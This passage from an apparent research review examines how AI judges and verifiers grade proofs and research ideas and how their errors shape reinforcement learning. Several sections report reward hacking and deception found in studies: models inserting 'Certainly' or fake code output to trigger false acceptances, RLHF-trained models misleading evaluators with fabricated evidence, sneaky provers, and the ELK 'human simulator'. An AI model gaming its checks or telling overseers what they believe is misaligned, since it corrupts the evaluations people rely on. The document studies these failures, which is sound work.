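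None of these is a penalty for an unusual method. The nearest case is a geometry problem that o3 solved with coordinates. The approach was valid, but o3 mislabeled a point, and ProofGrader then treated the later claims about angles and lines as unjustified. This kind of error might lower the grade of an unusual proof more, since a small gap is harder for a judge to fill when the argument is hard to predict. That is only a guess, because the researchers did not sort the proofs by method.

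When ProofGrader scored a proof too high, the proof's appearance was often the reason. Some of these proofs were organized like the marking scheme but rested on a false claim, and others used elaborate techniques without checking that they applied. So sophistication that the judge could not easily verify sometimes raised the score.

Without the grading scheme or the official solution, o3 scored weak proofs about 1.7 points too high. It also scored strong proofs 0.8 points lower than it did with that help. A judge without such help may therefore give the best proofs too little credit, even if its scores are too high on average. One likely reason is that it cannot tell how close a proof is to complete, so it defaults to middling scores.

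Even with full help, weaker judges scored proofs too high, by an average of 1.8 points for GPT-4o and 3.2 points for Llama 3.1 70B. No score can exceed 7, so this inflation mostly raises the scores of bad proofs. A stronger model with a correct proof would keep its score but lose most of its lead over a model with a wrong one.

### Fluent proofs that are false

In university mathematics, judges have more trouble with flawed proofs than with valid ones. In *QEDBench*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) had five models attempt 272 problems from ten subjects, mostly at advanced undergraduate level. Forty-eight experts graded the proofs and were told to give full credit to any complete proof, whatever its approach. Seven models then graded the same proofs. The experts gave 67.7% of the proofs a passing score, defined as at least 0.9 out of 1.

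| Judge | Flawed proofs passed | Valid proofs failed | All proofs passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 38.0% | about 9% | 74.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.6% | 12.3% | 72.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 74.8% | about 2% | 90.2% |

The two approximate figures follow from the other columns and the experts' pass rate. DeepSeek-V3 failed a larger share of valid proofs than any other judge, yet its overall pass rate was the closest to the experts'. Its errors partly canceled out, since the valid proofs it failed made up about 8% of all proofs and the flawed proofs it passed made up about 13%.

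Gonzalez and colleagues attribute DeepSeek-V3's rejections to an inability to go beyond standard proof templates. That would be a penalty on unfamiliar proofs, but their main results do not show that the rejected proofs were unusual. They also acknowledge that their expert grades may undercount valid non-standard proofs, so some proofs that the judges seemed to pass by mistake may have been correct.

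Judges were most clearly too harsh in complex analysis, where DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 scored proofs about 0.15 points out of 1 lower than the experts did. The researchers suggest that experts accept unstated steps in routine calculations, while model judges require them to be written out. If so, the judges penalized some of the most standard material in the collection for being too brief rather than for being unfamiliar. In combinatorics, where a proof often has to construct something new, the judges were too generous, by as much as 0.36 points for Llama 4 Maverick.

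These results fit the earlier finding that judges accept strong models' mistakes. But the judges also rejected 9 to 12% of valid proofs, which is not trivial, and the loss would matter a great deal if most of those proofs were original.

### Rules against obscure theorems

Sometimes the grading instructions explicitly penalize unfamiliar material. Dekoninck and colleagues collected 5,062 model-written proofs for 1,010 contest problems, and 13 judges with experience of olympiad mathematics marked the proofs correct or incorrect. The rules told them to mark a proof incorrect if it cited a "non-existing or unpopular" theorem that a quick online search would not find. A theorem with a Wikipedia article was acceptable. Model judges received the same rule, and the models writing the proofs were warned that they would get a zero for using research results not taught in ordinary courses.

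The rule is reasonable because models invent references. Gemini 2.5 Pro cited one geometry problem from a 2004 contest list in more than 15 of its proofs, often for questions unrelated to geometry, and it tended to do so where it seemed stuck. A grader with limited time cannot check every citation. But under the rule, a proof also fails if it correctly applies a real but little-known theorem, and a stronger model can probably recall more such theorems than its judge can.

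Model judges may not enforce rules like this consistently. Gonzalez and colleagues tried a second rubric that penalized proofs for using advanced theorems without deriving them. This rubric barely changed GPT-5.2 Pro's agreement with the experts, and the judges' average score for Gemini 3.0 Pro's proofs fell only from 0.957 to 0.926.

Ma and colleagues used nearly the same warning when they generated their proofs, so both collections probably contain few proofs that rely on obscure results. This makes it hard to study how judges treat such proofs. Dekoninck and colleagues also let their human judges decline to grade a proof that was too complex or convoluted, which may have removed more of the unusual ones.

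The judges' overall accuracy on this collection gives only indirect evidence. On 292 test proofs, GPT-5 agreed with the human verdict 89.3% of the time, close to the 90.4% agreement between two human judges. Qwen3-8B agreed 64.4% of the time, about what it would have scored by rejecting every proof, since only 36% were correct.

Dekoninck and colleagues tested eight judges with and without the official solution. Accuracy changed by about three points or less for seven of them, and none of the changes was statistically significant. If seeing the official solution made judges reject every solution that took a different approach, their accuracy should have dropped. It could still have made them reject some of these solutions, because it may also have helped them catch errors, which would offset the loss in accuracy.

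Some evidence suggests that training a judge on one kind of proof helps it less with other kinds. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the human verdicts, almost all of which were on proofs for high-school contest problems. Its accuracy rose from 70.7% to 83.8% on similar problems but only from 72.1% to 75.0% on undergraduate problems, so most of the improvement did not carry over to less familiar mathematics. The figures do not show whether its remaining mistakes were rejections of correct proofs.

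A direct test would require few new proofs because the collection already contains about 2,200 correct ones. Annotators could label each by whether it follows the official solution. Comparing how often a judge accepts each group on the same problem would show whether it penalizes proofs that take a different approach.

### Formal proof checkers

A formal proof checker replaces the judge's opinion with a calculation. One of the most widely used is Lean, a programming language for writing theorems and proofs. In outline:

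1. The author writes the theorem in Lean, where every term has an exact definition.
2. The author writes a proof that uses only definitions, axioms and earlier theorems.
3. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows by the rules of logic and that the result is exactly the stated theorem.

Familiarity cannot affect the verdict of a proof assistant's kernel, because the kernel has no training data and no preferred solution. It accepts a proof if and only if every step follows, whether or not the approach is familiar. It could not find these proofs itself, so it is in a sense the weakest possible judge. It is reliable because a formal proof includes enough detail that checking each step takes no insight.

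AI systems used Lean for two important proofs in late 2026. In September, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to the company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), dozens of AI agents working under one researcher wrote it in 11 days. Mathematicians had accepted Andrew Wiles's proof since the 1990s, so the result was not new.

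VP ≠ VNP is a better example of an unfamiliar proof. The problem had been open since the late 1970s, so no judge could compare an attempt with a known solution. It concerns the permanent, a number calculated from a grid of numbers in the same way as the determinant but without the minus signs. The theorem says that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any polynomial as the grid grows. According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs on November 23, both with versions in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. A reader who finds the arguments strange can still rely on the computer's check.

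People still have to judge whether the formal statement matches the intended theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. If the author omits "positive", the statement becomes false, because a can be 0 and b can equal c. Accidentally including contradictory assumptions is worse, because any conclusion then follows and Lean will accept a worthless proof. Some of Lean's conventions can also surprise newcomers. For example, 2 − 3 equals 0 for natural numbers, which have no negatives.

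Checking the statement is usually much less work than checking the proof. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, but for VP ≠ VNP a reader also has to check the definitions of a computation, its size, and polynomial growth in that size. A model judge could help here, and a preference for familiar wording would do less harm than it would in judging proofs, since a good formal statement should resemble the standard one.

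The other limitation is that someone has to write the formal proof. Lean cannot check an ordinary written argument, and it rejects a translation with a missing step even if any mathematician could fill it in. This was a serious obstacle in 2025. Dekoninck and colleagues compared formal and ordinary proofs on problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate contest. The best openly available formal model solved fewer than 19% of the problems, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gave valid ordinary proofs for almost 83%. By late 2026, teams of AI agents could write formal proofs of very difficult results.

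### Judging whether a research idea is new

No program can check whether a research idea is new and worth pursuing, so researchers compare model judges with human reviewers, who may also be wrong. Judges in these tests must recognize novelty, so a typical error is to mistake an original idea for a routine one, or the reverse.

In *Is this Idea Novel?*, Schopf and Färber (2026) built RINoBench, a benchmark of 1,381 ideas from papers submitted in 2022 and 2023 to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. They kept papers whose reviewers' novelty ratings differed by no more than a point, and converted the average rating to a scale from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly novel). A judge reads a short description of an idea and the abstracts of related papers, about 25 on average, then gives a score with reasons. The models' reasons closely resembled the reviewers', but the models' scores differed significantly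 from the reviewers'.

A judge can look better than it is on such a scale by staying near the middle. If it gave every idea a 3, it would match the reviewers 32% of the time and be off by only 0.86 points on average, but it would miss all 168 of the most original ideas. Schopf and Färber therefore mainly use a measure that gives equal weight to each of the five levels, on which this judge would score about 0.1 out of 1. A cautious middle score still penalizes a stronger model's original idea, even if the judge never calls the idea bad.

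Model judges are also unstable. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) asked six judges to choose the more novel of two ideas on similar topics. One came from an accepted ICLR 2026 paper with top ratings whose reviewers had praised its originality. The other was less original and came from a rejected paper or was written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a single attempt.

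The largest effect came from removing one sentence from the prompt. The full prompt told the judge that reviewers at a leading conference had found one idea novel and the other not, and asked it to identify the novel one. The shortened prompt left out the reviewers and just asked which idea was novel. On pairs with a model-written idea, this change lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 52.6 points and changed 55.8% of its verdicts. Two different verdicts on the same pair cannot both be right, so GPT-5.4's judgments were unstable even if some of the labels are wrong.

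The accuracy figures depend on the labels, and nobody had reviewed the model-written ideas before the study. As a check, a computer science professor judged 30 pairs without knowing who wrote each idea. The professor chose the human idea in all 30, including 25 pairs that the strongest judge, Claude Opus 4.6, had got wrong. The accuracy measure also counted ties as failures, so a score below 50% does not necessarily mean a judge preferred the less original ideas.

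Sternlicht and colleagues found that letting judges look up earlier work helped only some of them. The researchers read ten cases in which seeing five related abstracts had changed a judge's verdict from correct to wrong. In one case, the judge had agreed with the reviewers that combining two concepts was novel. After seeing one paper on each concept, it rejected the idea as a direct combination of existing ingredients, although neither paper had combined them.

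Judges make mistakes like this partly because "novel" can mean different things. Many new ideas are combinations of old ones, and Schopf and Färber cite earlier work that counts a new combination as novel. Yet on their scale, an idea that combines known approaches in a new way may get only a 3. A judge must therefore decide whether a combination is surprising or obvious, and it may call one obvious only because it recognizes both parts.

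Telling judges to discount trivial combinations still helped, since every judge became less accurate on pairs with a model-written idea when the researchers removed that warning from the prompt. More reasoning and more expensive systems helped little. A newer model that could search the literature without limit scored 11 points below Claude Opus 4.6, which gave its verdict after reading five abstracts.

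### Do human reviewers mark down new ideas?

Human experts are a useful comparison because economists have measured how they treat novelty. In the best-known experiment, described in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016), a medical research university invited grant proposals and recruited 142 of its faculty to evaluate 150 submissions. The researchers randomly assigned evaluators to proposals, creating 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. They measured a proposal's novelty by how many of its pairs of medical keywords had never appeared together in earlier research.

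Highly novel proposals received lower scores. In a 2012 working paper on the experiment, an increase of one standard deviation in novelty lowered a proposal's expected rank by 4.5 percentile points, or about seven places out of 150. The penalty remained after various controls for quality, and doubts about feasibility explained less than half of it. But nobody carried out all the proposals to see which would succeed, so the experiment cannot show how many of the low scores were mistakes.

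The evaluators also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise, perhaps because specialists see more faults in work they understand well. So although they marked down proposals that were new to everybody, they were not simply penalizing whatever was unfamiliar to them personally. Danielle Li's *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017) found a different pattern at the US National Institutes of Health, where reviewers were better informed about proposals in their own area but also biased in favor of them.

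In *Bias against Novelty in Science* (2017), Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan studied all of the roughly 660,000 research articles from 2001 in a large citation database. They called a paper novel if its references combined journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and about 11% qualified. Novel papers appeared in less prestigious journals than otherwise similar papers and received fewer citations in the first few years. In the long run, however, highly novel papers were more likely to be among the most cited 1%. Their citation counts also varied more, so a cautious reviewer had some reason to see them as risky.

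Later research disputes both the measure and the general conclusion. Fontana, Iori and colleagues (2020), in *New and Atypical Combinations*, show that counting new journal combinations largely measures how interdisciplinary a paper is. The disadvantage for "novel" papers could therefore be a disadvantage for interdisciplinary ones.

In *Is Novel Research Worth Doing?*, Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022) examined both accepted and rejected submissions, 20,538 to the biology journals *Cell* and *Cell Reports* and 6,785 to 47 physics journals. The most novel fifth of submissions, measured by unusual combinations of cited journals, were 6.5 percentage points more likely to be accepted than the least novel fifth. Editors favored novelty even among manuscripts with similar recommendations from reviewers.

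These studies can all be right. Editors at journals such as *Cell* look for surprising results and can see finished work, while grant panels have to judge proposals for work that may fail. Authors may also send only their more convincing unusual papers to leading journals. Teplitskiy and colleagues found an even larger advantage, 16.3 points, for manuscripts whose references were mostly conventional. Reviewers and editors seem to like new ideas best when they come with plenty of familiar material.

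Schopf and Färber, as well as Sternlicht and colleagues, also grade the model judges by whether they agree with human reviewers about novelty. If reviewers had dismissed an idea that later proved important, a model that recognized its originality would be marked wrong.

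## What does a model learn from a judge that rejects correct answers?

A model in training moves towards the correct answers that its judge accepts and away from the ones it rejects. If the model can give the same answer in a form the judge accepts, false rejections usually just delay learning. If the judge rejects every correct answer to a certain kind of question, the model learns nothing useful from those questions. False acceptances tend to do more damage, because the model finds mistakes that earn rewards and learns to repeat them.

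### One group of eight answers

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used form of reinforcement learning for language models, compares several answers to the same question. With eight answers, it could go like this:

1. The model writes four correct answers by a familiar method, one correct answer by an unusual method, and three wrong answers.
2. The judge accepts the four familiar answers, which get a reward of 1. It rejects the other four, which get 0.
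3. The average reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is also 0.5. Each answer's "advantage" is its reward minus the average, divided by the standard deviation.
4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

| Answers | Reward from this judge | Advantage | Advantage with correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 familiar and correct | 1 | +1 | +0.77 |
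| 1 unusual and correct | 0 | −1 | +0.77 |
| 3 wrong | 0 | −1 | −1.29 |

If the judge rejects a correct answer that uses an unusual method, the answer gets a reward of −1, the same as a mistake, so the model becomes less likely to use that method again. Its accuracy on the question may still rise because the familiar method becomes more likely, so a developer who watches only accuracy would not notice that the model uses the unusual method less.

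On a hard question, the unusual answer may be the only correct one of the eight. If the judge accepts it, the answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and each of the seven wrong answers gets −0.38. If the judge rejects it, all eight rewards are zero, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

The effect of a judge's errors over a whole training run depends heavily on whether they follow a pattern. *Checking the Checkers* describes the simplest case, where the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is correct. A correct answer then receives an average reward of TPR and a wrong one receives 1 − TNR, so the difference between them is Youden's J. With a TPR of 0.85 and a TNR of 0.6, that difference is 0.45, so the training signal has 45% of its full strength but still favors correct answers.

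If a judge penalizes unfamiliar methods, a correct answer can earn less reward on average than a wrong one. Suppose the judge accepts 85% of correct answers that use a familiar method, 35% of correct answers that use an unfamiliar one, and 40% of wrong answers. Training discourages any kind of answer that earns less than the model's current average. As the model gets better at the familiar method, that average rises, and training discourages the unfamiliar method more strongly.

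### Correct answers in the wrong notation

Many developers train models on mathematics with a rule-based checker, a program that compares the model's final answer with a reference. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how often such a checker's rejections are mistaken. They had a model with 7 billion parameters answer each of more than 250,000 problems four times. Prime Verifier, a widely used checker, marked 226,000 of the answers wrong. Two language models then compared those answers with the references, and both judged 87,000 of them (38.5%) correct. The researchers read 200 of the 87,000 and disagreed with the models about only one.

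The 38.5% is a share of the rejected answers, not of all correct answers. If the checker accepted 700,000 correct answers, for example, it would have rejected about 11% of all correct answers.

The checker compared only final answers, so an unusual method could not cause a rejection by itself. The most common cause was ordinary words in the answer or the reference. The next most common were differences in formatting, such as a missing space, and in notation, such as x > 3 in one and (3, ∞) in the other. The rejected answers were unfamiliar in how they were written, but they contained no new ideas.

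Xu and colleagues then trained two Qwen models on 5,000 hard questions, with eight answers per question in each round. By the end, the checker had rejected at least one correct answer on 47% of the questions for one model and 51% for the other. Early in training, the checker found no correct answer among the eight for half of the questions, while the language models found none for only 35%. So on about 15% of the questions, the model being trained had produced a correct answer but learned nothing from it.

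To fix this, the researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, also called TinyV, to recheck every answer that Prime Verifier rejected. This added about 6% overhead to training. The table shows both models' final accuracy on four tests.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B, checker only | Qwen2.5-7B, with TinyV | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, checker only | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with TinyV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6% | 68.7% | 62.7% | 69.1% |
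| MATH | 72.4% | 73.4% | 79.8% | 80.8% |
| AMC | 44.6% | 43.4% | 48.2% | 53.0% |
| Olympiad Bench | 31.7% | 32.4% | 38.0% | 37.0% |

Both models improved clearly on HardVerify-Math, a set of questions that the researchers chose because their answers are hard to check. On the other tests, most scores rose or fell by about a point. The training questions were also chosen from those where the checker was known to reject correct answers, so the gains would probably be smaller with an ordinary training set. On the other hand, Prime Verifier marked the last three tests and may have rejected some correct answers from the models trained with TinyV.

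TinyV can only turn rejections into acceptances, so every error it adds is a false acceptance. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) shows how a tolerant checker can let mistakes through. The study rewrites some correct answers without changing their meaning, so any rejection is an error. It changes the meaning of others to look for false acceptances. One checker accepted every answer that was off by one when the correct number was 10,000 or more, and none when it was smaller, because its tolerance was proportional to the number.

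### When false rejections delay learning and when they stop it

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of error by adding them to a perfect checker. The models had to work out sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B started at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% when the checker made no errors.

| Error added to the checker | What happened to accuracy |
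|---|---|
| Gives some wrong verdicts at random | Rose more slowly to a similar level |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formatting mark | Rose more slowly to a similar level |
| Rejects correct answers in English | Rose after a longer delay |
| Accepts answers close to the correct number | Stopped rising too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Stopped rising too early |
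| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Fell to nearly zero |

The English rule is an extreme case of false rejection. At first the checker rejected almost every correct answer because both models normally wrote in English. Qwen switched to Chinese. OLMo inserted repetitive English words into its answers, and the language-detection software stopped classifying them as English. Once the rule stopped rejecting their answers, both models could learn the arithmetic.

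Both models got better at sums but stopped writing normal English, and the accuracy figures show only the improvement. Accuracy figures could also miss the harm if a judge rejected an unusual but useful method, because the model would stay accurate by using a familiar method while its users lost the unusual one.

The models recovered because they could express the same correct answer another way. Egashira and colleagues point out that if a checker rejects every answer to questions from one domain, the model gets no useful signal there and cannot improve. A judge that is wrong about the answer itself is worse, because it rejects the correct answer however the model words it and accepts answers that repeat its mistake, so training rewards the mistake. This judge makes false acceptances as well as false rejections, so the mild results for false rejections alone don't apply to it.

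False acceptances did more damage because the models learned to trigger them. A checker that accepted answers close to the correct number was accepting nearly every wrong answer by about step 50 of 500, which left the models little to learn from. When the trigger was "Certainly", the models mostly put the word in front of ordinary reasoning. When it was "python", they wrote something that looked like code, followed by a made-up result.

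The checker's initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. Accepting near misses on only one side of the correct number is a smaller error than accepting them on both sides, but it led to worse results, probably because it taught the models to guess consistently too high or too low. Using a perfect checker on one step in ten was enough to mostly repair training that had stalled, but to prevent a collapse it had to be used on every second step.

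The researchers chose these errors themselves and tested them on simple arithmetic. Real judges make several kinds of error at once, so it is uncertain how often each outcome occurs in practice.

### Rare correct answers can lose even with a perfect checker

Training can fail to reinforce an unusual correct answer even when the judge accepts it. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) trained a model to write proofs in Lean, where a proof's familiarity doesn't affect the verdict. The model attempted each of 9,600 theorems 32 times, and they updated it with GRPO after each batch.

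The researchers ranked the attempts at the first 800 theorems by their probability under the original model. Training was more likely to raise the probability of correct proofs that were already probable, and it almost never did so for the rarest ones. GRPO's objective doesn't favor probable answers, so He and colleagues suspect that the bias comes from the optimizer, the procedure that turns advantages into changes to the model.

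Rare solutions matter when a model can make many attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For a theorem with p = 1/500, the chance of at least one success in 512 attempts is 64%, and raising p by a fifth would increase that to 71%. Ordinary training improved the model's results with up to 16 attempts, but with very many attempts the trained model did worse than the original.

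He and colleagues therefore changed the reward so that rarer correct proofs earn more:

reward = R × (1 − β × (G − rank)/G).

Here R is 1 for a valid proof and 0 for an invalid one, and G is the number of attempts. The rank runs from 1 for the most probable attempt to G for the least probable, and β is 0.25. With 32 attempts, a valid proof earns 1 if it is the least probable attempt and about 0.76 if it is the most probable.

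Suppose a perfect judge accepts all five correct answers in the group of eight, the four familiar ones are the most probable in the group, and the unusual one is the least probable. The new reward raises the unusual answer's advantage from +0.77 to +1.09 and lowers the most probable answer's to +0.57. This helps only if the judge recognizes that the unusual answer is correct. If the judge rejects it, R is zero and the answer gets no reward, however rare it is.

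The results were positive but modest:

| Training method | Theorems solved, out of 9,600 |
|---|---|
| No training | 7,707 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 7,860 |
| Two optimization passes per batch, ordinary reward | 8,008 |
| One pass, new reward | 8,023 |
| Two passes, new reward | 8,065 |

A second pass over each batch helped almost as much as the new reward, perhaps because the first pass changes the probabilities of likely proofs as much as the method allows and the second then mainly affects the rarer ones. The last three methods also used a stronger penalty for moving away from the original model, but that penalty had little effect by itself.

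The researchers then trained a model on a larger set of theorems and compared it with DeepSeek's own reinforcement-trained version of the same prover. With 128 attempts on theorems held out from training, the new model solved 88.8%, compared with 87.5% for DeepSeek's. On miniF2F, a standard benchmark, the new model solved 50.6% and DeepSeek's solved 51.2%.

Training can also favor common answers because there are more of them. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth Solutions Can Improve LLMs*, call this "frequency dominance". They trained models on programming contests where each program earns a score instead of passing or failing. Suppose one of eight programs scores 100, five versions of a common approach score 80, and two programs fail and score 0. The best program has an advantage of +1.02 and each common one has +0.48. The five common programs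 total +2.39, so training favors their approach more than twice as strongly as the best one. Lin and colleagues reduce this effect by ranking the programs and giving the top one a distinctly higher reward.

Software gave the verdicts in both of these studies. When rewards come from people's ratings, typicality bias can push the model further towards common answers.

### Learning to convince the judge

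Weaker judges accept a strong model's mistakes more often than they reject its correct answers, so training may teach the model to make convincing mistakes. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with human judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), a reward model usually supplies the rewards.

The researchers trained models with 7 billion parameters to answer questions about long passages and argue for their answers, and to write programs. People then judged each model's answers from before and after training. They had three minutes for a reading question and ten for a program, which they could run on their own test cases.

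| Task and source of the reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chat preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely improved. For the last two columns, Wen and colleagues used only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise doesn't come from a change in which questions it missed.

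After training, the reading models argued more consistently for their wrong answers, and people found their invented evidence more convincing. In one case, an evaluator accepted a wrong answer because of fabricated statistics. The programming reward was modeled on the evaluators, who typically wrote two or three simple tests per program. After training, the model's wrong programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote, and the programs were also harder to read.

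A model trained with accurate rewards became more accurate and misled people far less often when it was wrong. So the flaws in the reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, were probably responsible.

Newer studies show that this problem can still occur. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites an audit of two collections of programming tasks, in which the tests for 25 to 28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. These tests accept the same wrong program every time, so a model could learn to write it, whereas random errors have no pattern to learn.

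A developer may not be able to tell that this is happening. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the rewards and answers seen during training are generally not enough to detect which errors the checker accepts. Extra checks on some of the answers can provide the missing information. In their experiments, a correction based on these checks reduced accepted errors and increased the share of correct answers.

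Another proposal is to learn mainly from rejections. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a model that checked its own answers to olympiad problems flagged only 9 to 13% of the wrong ones, but nearly every answer it flagged was wrong. The paper therefore treats rejected answers as known mistakes and accepted answers as unconfirmed.

Training a model on a judge's rejections makes sense only if the judge rarely rejects correct answers. In the earlier example of a judge marking 200 answers from a model with 90% accuracy, 20 of the 38 rejected answers were correct, so training on those rejections would discourage more correct answers than wrong ones.

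### Rewarding answers that a weaker judge can follow

Developers can also keep the weak judge and train the strong model to write for it. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tried this at OpenAI with grade-school math problems (*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, 2024).

In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), researchers first trained a model only to get the right final answer. Its accuracy rose, but it began to solve each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. People with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when judging these solutions as when judging less optimized ones. Accurate rewards can therefore produce answers that a weaker judge has trouble recognizing as correct.

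The alternative method uses a large model, the prover, and a much smaller verifier. Each round has three steps:

1. The researchers train the verifier to distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones, using problems with known answers.
2. They train the prover in two roles. In the "helpful" role it earns rewards for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly, and in the "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.
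3. They add the new solutions to the verifier's training data for the next round, so that it learns to catch mistakes that fooled it before.

In the version that worked best, V′ is the verifier's score for a solution minus the group's average score. When V′ is positive, the helpful prover's reward is V′ for a correct solution and −V′ for a wrong one. When V′ is zero or less, the reward is −1 whether or not the solution is correct.

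A correct solution with a below-average score therefore gets −1, as the unusual answer did in the group of eight. Here the penalty is deliberate, because the prover is supposed to find a correct solution that the verifier can follow.

After several rounds, the helpful prover was more accurate than the original model, and people could judge its solutions about as well as the original model's. But it gained only about half as much accuracy as the model trained for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the final accuracies at about 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained for correctness alone. This loss of accuracy is known as the "legibility tax".

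The method's results also depended on how weak the verifier was. They were similar for verifiers pretrained with about 1/1,000 to 1/60 of the prover's compute. At 1/10,000, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to follow. With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but still hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a verifier can be too weak to check the work at all, and that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself. They note that they may not have found the best settings for these sizes.

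To avoid the loss of accuracy, Kim and Lee trained one model to solve the problems and a second to translate its solutions into a form that a small verifier could check. The solver was 57.0% accurate and the translated solutions were 56.9% accurate, compared with 22.3% when a single model did both jobs. The single model's low accuracy may have another cause, since it had no separate space to reason before writing its solution.

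This could preserve a strong model's unusual solution that a weak judge would otherwise reject, because the solver does not need the judge's approval. However, Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. A translation also only has to reach the same final answer, so it may replace the solver's unusual argument with a more conventional one. Both methods need training problems with known answers, which are hard to find in areas where the strong model is more capable than anyone who could check its work.

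## Can weaker judges bring out what a stronger model knows?

Weaker judges can bring out some of what a stronger model knows, but no method tested so far does this reliably when the judge's beliefs are wrong. A strong model trained on a weaker model's labels usually becomes more accurate than the labels, although it copies some of their mistakes. Methods that replace the judge with a check on whether the model's answers are consistent with each other do well on standard tests, but they often fail when a feature other than truth stands out in the data. Debate helps some weak judges, mostly by exposing wrong answers.

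### Reporting what the judge would believe

A model that has worked out the right answer may still learn to give a different one, because the judge rewards whichever answer the judge believes. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrate this problem with an imaginary vault, where an AI system operates the machinery that protects a diamond. The system predicts what the security camera will show after each possible plan, and people approve the plans whose predicted video looks good. Some plans might let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that it still shows the diamond. To predict that video correctly, the system must in some sense have worked out that the tampering will happen.

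The developers could therefore add a "reporter", a part of the model that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They would train it on the answers of people who have watched the video. This training could produce a "direct translator", which puts what the system has worked out into human terms, or a "human simulator", which reports what a person would believe after watching the video.

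| What happens | What people believe after the video | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vault stops the thief | The diamond is there | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| The thief takes the diamond in full view | The diamond is gone | "No" | "No" |
| The thief takes it and tampers with the camera | The diamond is there | "No" | "Yes" |

The reporters differ only in the last row, where the people are wrong. If the training data includes that row, the human simulator matches all three labels and the direct translator only two, so training favors the simulator. If the developers leave out every case that people might misjudge, both reporters match all the remaining labels. Christiano and colleagues point out that it is then unclear which one training would produce.

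One proposal is to reward the reporter for giving answers that depend on what really happens. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes two worlds with identical video, one where the diamond is safe and one where it is gone. The direct translator can give different answers in the two worlds, but the human simulator has to give the same answer in both. However, a reporter could also pass this test by changing an irrelevant detail of its answer.

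The same incentive exists with any weaker judge. Suppose a judge is right about 90 of 100 questions and never changes its mind, and a stronger model knows all 100 answers. The model scores 90 points by reporting what it knows and 100 by reporting what the judge believes. Honest answers lose points only on the ten questions where the judge could have learned something. The penalty on hedging similarly encourages models to hide doubt. A formal proof checker has no beliefs for a model to copy, but most questions can't be checked that way.

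The vault is a thought experiment, so it doesn't show how often real models do this. The experiments in which training raised human approval without raising accuracy fit the theory, but they don't show that the models knew the right answers.

### Training a strong model on weak labels

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested the problem by using a small model in place of the human judge. The experiment, done at OpenAI, had three steps:

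1. Train a small model on correct labels for a task. This is the weak supervisor.
2. Have it label new examples, and train a large model on those labels. This is the strong student.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels, to see how well it can do. This is the strong ceiling.

The main measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − supervisor's accuracy).

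If the supervisor is 60% accurate, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%, the PGR is 0.5. A student that only imitates its supervisor has a PGR of 0.

The students nearly always did better than their supervisors, but how much better depended on the task.

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students |
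| Finding the best move in chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when the two models were close in size |
| Predicting which chat answer people prefer | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% |

The last result is the least encouraging for this subject, because a model that predicts people's preferences is itself a judge.

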